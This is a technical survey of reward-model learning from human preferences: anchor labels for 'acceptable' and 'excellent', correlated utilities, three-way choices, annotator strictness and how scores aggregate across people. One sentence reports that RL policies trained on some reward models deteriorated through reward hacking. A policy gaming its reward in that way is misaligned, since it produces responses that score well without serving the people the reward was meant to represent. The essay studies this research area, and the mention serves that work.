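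Placing the levels at 0 and 1 is still a convention, but all prompts now share the same zero and unit instead of each having its own. This requires annotators to mean the same thing by "acceptable" for a poem and for a medical answer.

The two shares identify the mean and the variance without any comparisons, but comparisons can add precision and check the model. If a second response had a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation of 0.67, the first should beat it 76% of the time. A different share would show that something in the model is wrong.

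Assuming a normal shape matters less here than for comparisons, but it still affects the estimates. With a logistic distribution instead, the same two shares give a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.74. With no assumption about shape, the standard deviation has no upper limit, because the shares don't determine how far below 0 the lowest utilities are or how far above 1 the highest are.

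Estimating a variance for a single response takes many annotators. In the example, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation would be about 0.08 with 100 annotators and about 0.34, half the standard deviation itself, with five. So in practice a reward model has to pool data from similar responses. Fang and colleagues prove that the error of such a model shrinks to zero as the numbers of comparisons and anchor labels both increase, if the true mean and variance change smoothly with the features of the response. They add that anchors work badly if they are so close together that the two shares are nearly the same, or so extreme that almost every response falls on one side.

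### Tests with anchors from other models

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, four comparison datasets with several votes per pair. Their target for each pair was the share of votes instead of the majority's choice. The datasets had no labels for "acceptable" or "excellent", so the researchers scored each response with other models. They used a public Skywork reward model and two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4. Each DeepSeek score was a weighted sum of marks for six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity. The researchers placed the anchors at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, so each response counted as bad, normal or good.

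The next table gives the accuracy of their smallest reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. These reward models are built on a Llama model with one billion parameters.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
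| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The Gaussian model was worse than Bradley–Terry on three of the four datasets without anchors and usually better with them, but the largest gains were on MultiPref, where the two baselines did worse than guessing. A three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% with Bradley–Terry and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 improved little, from 87.1% with Bradley–Terry to 88.2% with the plain Gaussian model and between 87.6% and 88.8% with anchors.

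Gains were smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. None of the smallest anchored models beat Bradley–Terry by more than 1.3 percentage points, and some did slightly worse.

Fang and colleagues also used the three-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to select responses and train policies. In best-of-$N$ selection, a language model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks one. They tested this on 500 prompts with up to 64 responses each, using a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, as a stand-in for human judgment. UltraRM-13b scored the anchored models' picks higher than the baselines' picks, and Skywork's anchors gave the best results. In reinforcement learning, the policies trained with the plain Gaussian model and with Bradley–Terry on majority votes soon deteriorated through reward hacking, while those trained with anchored models stayed stable.

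The best-of-$N$ experiment provides the most direct evidence that the variance itself is useful. Ranking responses by a lower percentile of the anchored model's distribution, which penalises the standard deviation more heavily, led to better picks. Both rankings use the same trained model and labels, so extra information in the anchors can't explain the difference.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a benefit. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers scores equal to the true reward plus normally distributed noise whose size depends on the true reward. As $N$ grows, the true reward of the selected response approaches the level at which the noise is largest. If that level is below average, the selection is worse than picking at random. Penalising the standard deviation would counteract this if the standard deviation reflects errors in the score, but it might not help if the standard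 deviation reflects only disagreement between people.

### What the anchor labels contribute

In the theory, each anchor label records whether a fresh draw from a response's utility distribution exceeds a given level. In the experiments, the labels come from thresholding another model's scores. The DeepSeek judges ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, and each response received one score from a given source. If a reward model could predict these scores perfectly, it would assign each anchor a probability of 0 or 1, and the implied standard deviation would be close to zero even for a response that people strongly disagreed about. Any spread the model learns from these anchors therefore reflects how hard the judge's score is to predict. Only the comparisons contain information about disagreement between annotators.

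Even that information is limited, because Fang and colleagues discarded pairs with evenly split votes, which are among the most divisive, and the votes in PersonalLLM came from ten reward models rather than people.

The anchors also supply a lot of information about *average* quality. On RewardBench, the Skywork model that provided them scores 93.1%, and the two DeepSeek judges score 86.1% and 81.7%. The improvements could therefore come from learning to imitate a better judge. Imitation doesn't explain everything, since the three-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors from the weakest judge reached 83.8%, higher than that judge's score. But that model also learned from human comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the variance was responsible.

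An ablation could separate these explanations by giving a Bradley–Terry model the same anchor labels, with two thresholds on its score and the same noise for every response, and comparing it with the anchored Gaussian model. Fang and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they varied the number of anchor labels and found that the anchored model beat nearly all the baselines with half the labels. In a simulation, they replaced up to 40% of the labels with wrong ones, and the anchored model still did better than the plain Gaussian one. Both results show that the labels are useful but do not explain why.

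The simulation is better evidence for the theory, because its anchor labels were real draws from each response's distribution. The anchored model recovered both the true means and the true standard deviations, but the model without anchors did not. Nobody knows the true values for HelpSteer2. Fang and colleagues report that the plain Gaussian model's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated there and that anchors weakened the correlation. We would expect a strong correlation if training had drifted towards something like the second account in the five-response example, but weakening it doesn't make the new standard deviations correct.

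*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closer to separating the two effects. Its reward model outputs a categorical distribution over nine levels, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9. On identical data, a 32-billion-parameter model lost 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points on various benchmarks when the researchers replaced this distribution with a Bradley–Terry score. So a distribution can improve accuracy a little without extra labels.

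The researchers then added labels of good, normal or bad, which confined a response to the top, middle or bottom three levels. With labels mostly from an AI, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 67.3% on questions with checkable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. Careful manual labels for role-playing conversations helped more reliably, raising a smaller model's overall score from 68.1% to 70.2%. These tests measured how well the models judge quality, and none compared a predicted spread with disagreement between people.

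Human anchor labels already exist for one of the datasets, HelpSteer2. Three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues released the individual ratings. A developer could treat a rating of at least 3 as passing the lower anchor and at least 4 as passing the higher one. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict the distribution of these ratings ranked divided pairs above others 65% of the time, compared with 58% for their Gaussian model trained on comparisons. Ratings from several people thus seem to contain information about disagreement that comparisons lack, though 65% is far from reliable.

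### Strict and lenient annotators

Human anchors raise a problem of their own, because one person's "acceptable" may be another's "excellent". Suppose annotators differ in strictness, so that each adds a personal amount to both thresholds. If these amounts are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\omega$, and unrelated to what the annotators think of the response, then

$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{\sqrt{s^2+\omega^2}}\right).$$

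The two-anchor formula now returns $\sqrt{s^2+\omega^2}$ instead of $s$. In the earlier example, if $\omega=0.5$, the estimate of 0.67 would correspond to a true standard deviation of 0.45. The mean is unaffected. If the same annotators judge every response, $\omega$ is constant, so the anchors still show which responses have larger variances.

Comparisons can expose the problem, because a person's strictness doesn't affect which of two responses they choose. In the earlier example, two responses have means of 0.67 and 0 and estimated standard deviations of 0.67. If the estimates from the anchors were correct, the first response would win 76% of the time. If both true standard deviations are 0.45, it wins 85% of the time. A developer who observed 85% could conclude that annotators differ in strictness, although correlated utilities could also explain the higher win rate.

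Annotators may also space their standards differently. In Liu and colleagues' model, each person's utility is the shared reward times that person's consistency, so a utility threshold of 1 corresponds to a reward of 1 for someone with a consistency of 1 and 0.5 for someone with a consistency of 2. An analyst using the anchors would treat this as a difference of opinion about the response.

Survey researchers handle such cases with anchoring vignettes, a method that the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues introduced in 2004. People rate their own situation, such as their health or their say in politics, and then rate several short descriptions of fictional people on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so researchers can use differences in those ratings to estimate how each person uses the scale and correct the self-ratings. For language models, every annotator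 could rate the same few reference responses along with the new ones. An annotator who calls most of the reference responses unacceptable probably has high standards.

The method assumes that everyone perceives each vignette in the same way, and that each person judges the vignettes by the same standards as everything else. The first assumption is a problem when measuring differences in taste. If the reference responses are long, an annotator who likes short answers will appear strict. References on which tastes hardly matter, such as answers to an arithmetic problem with errors of increasing size, would be safer. But someone who is strict about arithmetic may be lenient about style, in which case a correction based on arithmetic would be wrong for poems.

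## Correlated rewards and choices among three responses

Recovering a variance for each response from comparisons relied on the assumption that the utilities of different responses vary independently, which is doubtful for responses to the same prompt. If two answers are long and a third is short, someone who dislikes one long answer for its length will probably dislike the other too. The rewards of the two long answers are then positively correlated across people, and the rewards of a long answer and the short one may be negatively correlated. Pairwise labels can't determine these correlations, but choices among three responses provide a good deal of information about them.

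### The red bus and the blue bus

Germán Rodríguez describes the standard example, in which commuters can take a train, a red bus or a blue bus. Suppose half of them prefer the train to either bus, and nobody cares about the colour of the bus. Commuters would then split 50–50 between any two options. When all three are available, we would expect half the commuters to take the train and a quarter to take each bus.

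The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets, the multinomial logit model, predicts something else. The probability of choosing option $i$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}}.$$

Three even pairs imply three equal rewards, so each option gets a third of the commuters. Adding the blue bus therefore cuts the train's share from a half to a third, even though the buses differ only in color. This happens because the odds between two options, $e^{r_i-r_j}$, don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed it as an axiom of choice in 1959, and the economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later that it fails for similar options. The random utility model behind the formula gives each bus an independent error, so the blue bus gets a separate chance to beat the train,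 even though a commuter who prefers the train to the red bus will almost certainly prefer it to the blue one too.

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, makes the same point with two bicycles and a pony, and shows that the problem isn't limited to the logit formula. In any model whose choice probabilities depend only on average utilities, if people split evenly between the options in every pair, the three averages must be equal, so each option must get a third of the choices when all three are offered. A probit model with independent errors of equal variance has the same problem. McFadden thought a normal model with correlated utilities had the most potential, if researchers could overcome the difficulty of computing it.

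For three options with equal average utilities, *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020) gives the probability that option $j$ is a person's favourite as

$$p_j=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\varrho_j}{2\pi},$$

where $\varrho_j$ is the correlation between the two utility differences that compare $j$ with each of the other options. If every utility has variance 1, the buses have correlation $\kappa$ and the train is independent of both, then $\varrho=(1+\kappa)/2$ for the train.

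| Correlation between the buses | Share in every pair | Train chosen from three | Each bus chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50% | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 44.9% | 27.5% |

The train's share approaches one half as the correlation approaches 1. Someone who saw only the pairwise choices could not tell which row was right.

### Two accounts of the same three pairs

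Even pairs are a special case, so consider responses A, B and C of different average quality. Annotators prefer A to B 69% of the time, B to C 69% and A to C 84%. If utilities are jointly normal with means $r_i$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference $U_i-U_j$, then

$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),\qquad \sigma_{ij}^2=\mathrm{Var}(U_i)+\mathrm{Var}(U_j)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_i,U_j).$$

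The three shares correspond to values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the fraction in brackets. The table gives two accounts that fit them.

| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Means of A, B and C | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Standard deviation of A − B | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of B − C | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of A − C | 1 | 1.5 |
| A preferred to B | 69% | 69% |
| B preferred to C | 69% | 69% |
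| A preferred to C | 84% | 84% |
| Favourite among the three: A | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Favourite among the three: B | 27.2% | 29.2% |
| Favourite among the three: C | 9.7% | 2.9% |

The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C in the first account and is twice as large in the second. Unlimited labels would identify the ratio of these gaps if the noise were the same for every pair, but not if it can differ from pair to pair. The labels still identify the order of the means, because the response preferred more than half the time in a pair always has the higher mean.

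A fit to all three shares requires $\sigma_{AC}=(\sigma_{AB}+\sigma_{BC})/2$, and no standard deviation of a difference can exceed the sum of the other two, so the ratio of the gaps must lie between 1/3 and 3. Over that range, the share of people whose favourite is C runs from almost 0 to 15.9%. McFadden notes that pairwise choices limit how common each ranking can be. Here, C can't be the favourite of more people than the 15.9% who prefer it to A, so assuming normal utilities doesn't narrow the range.

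Account 2 also can't arise from independent utilities, because the variances of A, B and C would have to be 2.625, 1.375 and −0.375, and a variance can't be negative. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, gives a similar example and warns that software forced to assume independence would probably produce estimates at the edge of the permitted values. With pairwise data, this sign of a problem would be absent, because a reward model with independent variances could fit every share perfectly with Account 1 when Account 2 was true.

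### Why more pairs do not help

Bunch counts what choices of any kind could reveal about a correlated probit model. With $n$ responses there are $n-1$ gaps between means and $n(n-1)/2$ variances of differences, and one of these numbers only sets the unit. That leaves

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}+n-2$$

unknowns, against $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise shares. There are always $n-2$ unknowns too many. For three responses the count is four unknowns and three shares, and for ten it is 53 and 45. Researchers have overlooked such limits before. Bunch cites a published study of travel choices between two options that treated a covariance parameter as estimable when none was.

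Counting suggests this but doesn't prove it. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for three or more responses and for any means and any covariance matrix that leaves some randomness in every comparison, infinitely many other combinations of means and covariances imply exactly the same pairwise shares. This holds even after fixing the zero and the unit of reward.

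In the main case, no two means are equal. The means can then move slightly in any direction, and every share stays the same if each $\sigma_{ij}$ is multiplied by the same factor as the gap between $i$ and $j$. If the change is small enough, the new standard deviations still belong to a valid covariance matrix. When two means are equal, the share is 50% whatever $\sigma_{ij}$ is, so the covariance between those two responses can change instead.

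The proof also shows that the $n-2$ surplus unknowns are the relative positions of the means. If a developer knew the true means, and all of them differed, the shares would determine every $\sigma_{ij}$.

The theorem concerns shares for separate pairs. If one annotator instead compares A with B, B with C and A with C, and their utilities stay the same throughout, the three answers form a ranking. This contains more information than shares collected from a different group for each pair. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* covers judges who make several comparisons, and reports that a correlated Thurstone model needs $n+2$ constraints on its means and covariances, which leaves the same number of unknowns as Bunch's count. But a developer who splits such data into single pairs, without keeping track of which ones came from the same annotator, loses the extra information.

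### How a favourite among three reveals the correlation

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices identify the means and covariances, apart from the zero and the unit. Their argument uses the share of people who prefer each ranking of three responses. A developer can get these shares by asking for full rankings, or by combining favourites with pairwise labels:

$$P(C\succ B\succ A)=P(B\succ A)-P(B\text{ is the favourite}).$$

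Anyone who prefers B to A either likes B best or prefers C to B. Subtracting the people who like B best from those who prefer B to A therefore leaves those who rank C first, B second and A third.

The proof first uses each pairwise share to find a standardised gap $z_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)/\sigma_{ij}$, as before. A is the favourite if it beats both B and C. The differences $U_A-U_B$ and $U_A-U_C$ are jointly normal, so the probability that A is the favourite depends only on $z_{AB}$, $z_{AC}$ and the correlation $\varrho_A$ between the differences. With the two gaps fixed, this probability strictly increases with $\varrho_A$, because the two wins then tend to occur together, so only one value of $\varrho_A$ fits the observed share for which A is the favourite.

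The correlations then determine the relative sizes of the standard deviations. By the definition of a correlation,

$$\varrho_A=\frac{\sigma_{AB}^2+\sigma_{AC}^2-\sigma_{BC}^2}{2\,\sigma_{AB}\,\sigma_{AC}},$$

which is the law of cosines from school geometry. If we draw a triangle whose sides have lengths $\sigma_{AB}$, $\sigma_{BC}$ and $\sigma_{AC}$, then $\varrho_A$ is the cosine of the angle at corner A. Knowing the angles gives the shape of the triangle but not its size. Account 1 has three angles of 60 degrees, and Account 2 has angles of about 29, 47 and 104 degrees. In the bus example, two corners are close together and the train is far from both.

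Once the shape is known, multiplying each $z_{ij}$ by $\sigma_{ij}$ gives the gaps between the means. With more than three responses, the triangles ABC and ABD share the side AB, which fixes their relative size. Chains of shared sides connect all the triangles, so only the overall unit of length remains arbitrary.

With three responses, best-of-three labels alone can't identify the four unknowns, because they provide only two independent shares. Labels on the three pairs add three more, for a total of five. The extra share lets us check the model, because the three angles must add up to 180 degrees. They might not if utilities aren't normal, or if seeing a third response changes how people judge the other two.

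No number of pairwise labels could distinguish the two accounts, but about 75 three-way choices could. C is the favourite of 9.7% of people in one account and 2.9% in the other, and that many choices would put these figures two standard errors apart.

### Rare rankings and the amount of data

Estimating every mean and covariance is harder than choosing between two candidates. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability if the number of rankings is at least of order

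$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^{2}\,\gamma^{24}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ is the share of people who hold the rarest ranking of any three responses. The algorithm saves effort by using fewer than $n^2$ of the possible triples, so for 100 responses it needs fewer than 10,000 of the 161,700.

The exponent of 24 makes the guarantee useless in practice. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies the bound by almost 17 million. The rarest ranking has a share of 3.6% in Account 1 and 1.3% in Account 2, so the bound is roughly 100 billion times larger for Account 2. Even if all six rankings are equally common, $\gamma^{-24}$ is about $5\times10^{18}$.

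The true requirement is probably far smaller. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that every pair of responses must appear together in a number of rankings proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The total must therefore grow with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, as in the guarantee. But this lower bound doesn't contain $\gamma$, so how much rare rankings increase the requirement remains open. They must increase it somewhat, because if one of three responses is gibberish, almost nobody will rank it first, and the data will contain very little information about how its utility varies with the others'.

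### Tests on simulated people, sushi, jokes and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether correlations improve predictions. They drew six options for each person, revealed how the person ranked four of them, and predicted which of the other two the person preferred. A logit model can't use the revealed ranking because it makes the same prediction for everybody. A correlated model can use it to predict, for instance, that someone who ranked two long answers at the top will prefer another long one.

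The table gives median accuracies on simulated people whose utilities followed a probit model.

| Means | Correlations | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on three-way choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Strong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| All equal | Random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Random | None | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Random | Strong | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random | Random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

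As the theory predicts, only the three-way choices helped estimate the correlations when mean rewards were equal. In the third row, the rewards were uncorrelated, but the model fitted to pairs estimated nonzero correlations, which made it do worse than logit.

In the fourth row, pairs did as well as three-way choices, although by the theorem they can't have identified the covariances. When the means differ, only $n-2$ unknowns remain free, and the solutions that fit the pairs may be similar enough to make nearly the same predictions. We can't infer how large the identified set is from a failure of identification alone.

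The gains over logit on human preferences were small. On one set of sushi rankings, the only dataset in which every person ranked every option, accuracy was 0.68 for a probit trained on three-way choices, 0.66 for logit and 0.65 for a probit trained on pairs. On jokes, the three-way probit and logit both reached 0.61. On films from Netflix and MovieLens, their accuracies were between 0.57 and 0.62 and differed by no more than about 0.01 in any test. The probit trained on pairs was usually worse than both. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gains to large differences in the options' average popularity, which logit captures well.

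Correlation made more difference when choosing sushi for a short menu. The aim was to maximize the average utility of each person's favourite item on the menu. The best menu of two was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna under logit, ordinary tuna and sea urchin under the probit trained on three-way choices, and fatty tuna and eel under the probit trained on pairs. Sea urchin divides people, and those who like it tend to care less for tuna. Menus of two or three items from the three-way model included more people's first choice. The same problem arises when a chatbot offers a user two drafts, because a second draft much like the first adds little even if both are popular.

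### What three-way choices still miss

Adding the same constant to all three utilities for a prompt leaves three-way choices unchanged. The constant can vary from person to person, which makes correlation hard to distinguish from variance. In the bus example with a correlation of 0.9, all three utilities had variance 1. Independent utilities with variances of 0.1 for each bus and 1.9 for the train give the same distribution of utility differences, and so the same choice probabilities for every set of options. People may feel much the same about both buses, or the train may be unusually divisive. A reward penalty proportional to variance would be equal for all three options under the first description, but 19 times as large for the train as for a bus under the second.

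Cherapanamjeri and colleagues adopt the convention that each person's utilities add up to zero, so the correlations they report describe tastes relative to a person's average liking for all the films. The correlation is −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*, and 0.56 between the first two *Spider-Man* films. Suppose the utilities of *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* each have variance 1 under this convention. If people also differ in how much they enjoy films in general, and that enjoyment has variance 1 and is unrelated to their relative tastes, including it changes the correlation from −0.41 to about 0.30 without changing anyone's choices.

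Anchors can supply the missing information. If labels such as "acceptable" and "excellent" give the mean $r_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of each response, then pairs with unequal means give $\sigma_{ij}$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U_i,U_j)=\frac{s_i^2+s_j^2-\sigma_{ij}^2}{2}.$$

In the earlier example of strict and lenient annotators, the 85% win rate could equally come from a correlation of about 0.53. Strictness acts like an amount subtracted from every response's reward, so we can't tell from anchors or choices whether someone who approves of everything is lenient or really is that pleased.

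Choice data also cannot identify the unit of reward or much of the shape of its distribution. Suppose A is long, B is medium and C is short, and a person's utilities for them are $t$, 0 and $-t$, where $t$ is that person's taste for length. If half of the people have $t=1$ and the other half $t=-1$, they form two camps with equally strong and opposite preferences. If $t$ instead follows a standard normal distribution, many people barely care about length. In both populations, half of the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so each response is chosen equally often from any given set. A Gaussian model could therefore fit the two camps' choices while wrongly describing most people as having moderate preferences.

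### Training language models on ranked choices

Collecting choices among several responses needn't require a new kind of annotation. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, point out that InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, and that OpenAI then converted the rankings into pairs. Their own method trains the language model directly on the best response in a set, or on the best few in order. For a single best response, the logit version minimises

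$$-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}},$$

where $w$ is the chosen response and the rewards come from the policy's own probabilities, as in direct preference optimization.

Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the top two of five responses and compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The logit version won 47.7% of comparisons, while direct preference optimization on all the pairs implied by the same rankings won 38.5%. After an adjustment for length, the rates were 40.1% and 33.0%, so keeping each ranking intact instead of splitting it into pairs seems to help. Ordinary direct preference optimization did slightly better than the logit version on the adjusted measure, though, at 41.2%.

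They also tried a model in which choice probabilities depend only on the order of the responses. Its win rate rose from 48.7% with pairs to 50.5% with the best of three and 53.0% with the top two of five. Going from two responses to three raised the win rate by about one standard error and made no difference on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

These experiments show that training on larger sets is practical and that training time grows roughly in proportion to set size. They don't test whether this training recovers correlations between people's rewards. A single reward model supplied all the feedback, and the logit version still assumes independent errors, which is the assumption that fails in the bus example. To learn correlations, a developer would need three-way choices from many people and a model that includes covariance between responses. The rankings that annotators already produce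 could supply these choices if developers stored them whole.

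## The average and the spread of preferences across people

People differ in how much they like long answers, so the rewards of two long answers are correlated across people. A developer who trains one language model for everyone will want to know which response is better on average and how much opinions vary. Pairwise labels determine neither without further assumptions about people's tastes. Under some assumptions, the labels can determine the average and sometimes the spread. Choices among three responses, or several labels from each person, reveal much more.

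### Defining the average and the spread

Write $r_{ni}$ for person $n$'s reward for response $i$, and $\Delta_n=r_{n1}-r_{n2}$ for that person's reward gap. The population's mean gap is $\bar\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\Delta_n]$. The spread is the distribution of $\Delta_n$ around this mean, which shows, for instance, whether people cluster near the average or split into camps. If each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, the share who choose response 1 is

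$$P(1\succ 2)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta_n)].$$

Averaging rewards across people requires a common unit. Most of the models below get one by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so they treat very consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences.

The mean is one of the few summaries of rewards across people that choices can support. Even if a developer knew the exact choice probabilities of every type of person, each type's rewards would be known only up to an added constant. Suppose type A gives responses 1 and 2 rewards of 4 and 2, and type B gives them 1 and 2. A developer who wants to help whichever type is worse off would pick response 2, because its lowest reward is 2, while response 1's is 1. Adding 10 to both of type B's rewards changes nobody's choices, but type A is now worse off and response 1 becomes the better pick. The average reward of response 1 is 0.5 higher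 than that of response 2 in both cases. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages of the types' rewards rank responses in a way that doesn't depend on these constants.

The standard model of varying tastes is the mixed logit. Let $x$ be the difference between two responses in some list of features, such as length and accuracy, and let $\beta$ be a person's coefficients on those features. If $f$ is the density of $\beta$ across people, then

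$$P(1\succ 2)=\int \sigma(\beta^\top x)\,f(\beta)\,d\beta .$$

In 2000 Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. The idea behind the proof is to multiply all the model's utilities by a large number such as 1,000, then add standard Gumbel noise. The noise changes a choice only when two utilities were almost equal, so the choice probabilities hardly change. The new model is a mixed logit because only the Gumbel noise remains random once we fix a person's utilities.

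This flexibility doesn't help with identification. Multiplying the rewards by 10,000 instead of 1,000 would have fitted the choices about as well, but every reward, and therefore the mean, would be ten times larger. McFadden and Train's theorem guarantees that at least one distribution $f$ fits the choices, whereas identification requires that only one does.

### A majority for the worse response

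Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from response 1 compared with response 2, and the other 30% lose 10. The mean gap is $0.7\times 1-0.3\times 10=-2.3$, so response 1 is much worse on average. Yet the share who choose it is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-10)=0.512 .$$

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this share gives response 1 a score 0.05 *higher* than response 2's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse a general version of this example and point out that the harm has no limit. If the minority lost 1,000 instead of 10, the mean gap would be −299.3 and the share would still be 51.2%. People who lose 10 already reject response 1 99.995% of the time, so a greater loss can barely change their choices.

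The same share would arise if everyone had a gap of 0.05, and the labels can't be used to distinguish these populations. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that any method of estimating mean rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with two annotators, two responses and perfectly measured shares. For example, a share of 60% could come from two annotators who both have a gap of 0.41, or from one with a gap of 20 and another with a gap of −1.39, whose mean gap is 9.3. Shirali and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any anonymous data from several types of people.

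The labels do not identify the mean because the link function is curved. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that they would if the link were a straight line, because the average of the choice probabilities would then equal the choice probability at the average gap.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad the resulting choice can be when a developer can't recover the mean reward. They use distortion, a measure from voting theory. It is the best achievable mean reward divided by the mean reward of the policy the developer ends up with, in the worst case among populations that fit the labels. If all rewards in the example above lie between 0 and 1 and everyone chooses with a consistency of 10, the majority could value response 1 at 0.1 and response 2 at 0, and the minority could value them at 0 and 1. These rewards produce the same 51.2%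 share, but response 1 has a mean reward of 0.07 and response 2 has 0.30, so following the majority reduces the mean reward by a factor of 4.3.

Gölz and colleagues show that when each annotator labels one pair and consistency is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below about half the consistency. More consistent people are harder to serve because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. If a policy always gives the response that standard reward learning scores highest, its worst-case distortion is at least twice that bound and may grow with the square of the consistency. Nash learning from human feedback attains the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical population would lose.

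### Training follows the Borda count

Reward models trained on labels from different people still produce scores, so it is worth knowing what the scores measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that they rank responses by their Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against responses drawn from the same pool:

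$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The proof takes a few lines. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to each score $r(y)$ is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=B(y).$$

The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$. It is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. The result assumes unlimited labels, a separate score for every response, and pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from one pool. A real reward model has to share parameters between responses, so its ranking may differ from the Borda ranking.

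Borda counts reward broad acceptability. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of different lengths, judged by three equally common types of reader.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

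The medium summary has the lowest mean reward and the highest Borda count. Its lead in the fitted scores is only 0.013, so a trained policy would barely favour it, but the policy would also miss the other lengths' real advantage of 0.33.

The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer happens to sample. In another of their examples, type A gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean. If the third response makes up 2% of the samples and the other two are equally common, training ranks the second response highest. At 4%, it ranks the first response highest, even though preferences are the same, and unlimited labels would not remove the difference. Procaccia and colleagues raise the same concern about pools that contain many paraphrases of one answer, and propose giving less weight to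 responses that closely resemble others. This makes the scores more stable, but they still aren't mean rewards.

Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for the four possible answers among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The answer with the highest mean reward was "not at all likely". The Borda winner was the next answer up the scale, which was each group's second or third choice. A moderate change in how often each answer was sampled changed the Borda winner. The researchers picked this question from many, so the result shows that such reversals can happen with real opinions but not how often.

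Aouad and colleagues describe the bias in terms of people instead of responses. If rewards are linear in the features and the feature differences $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, a Bradley–Terry fit gives

$$\hat\beta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma'(\beta^\top x)\big].$$

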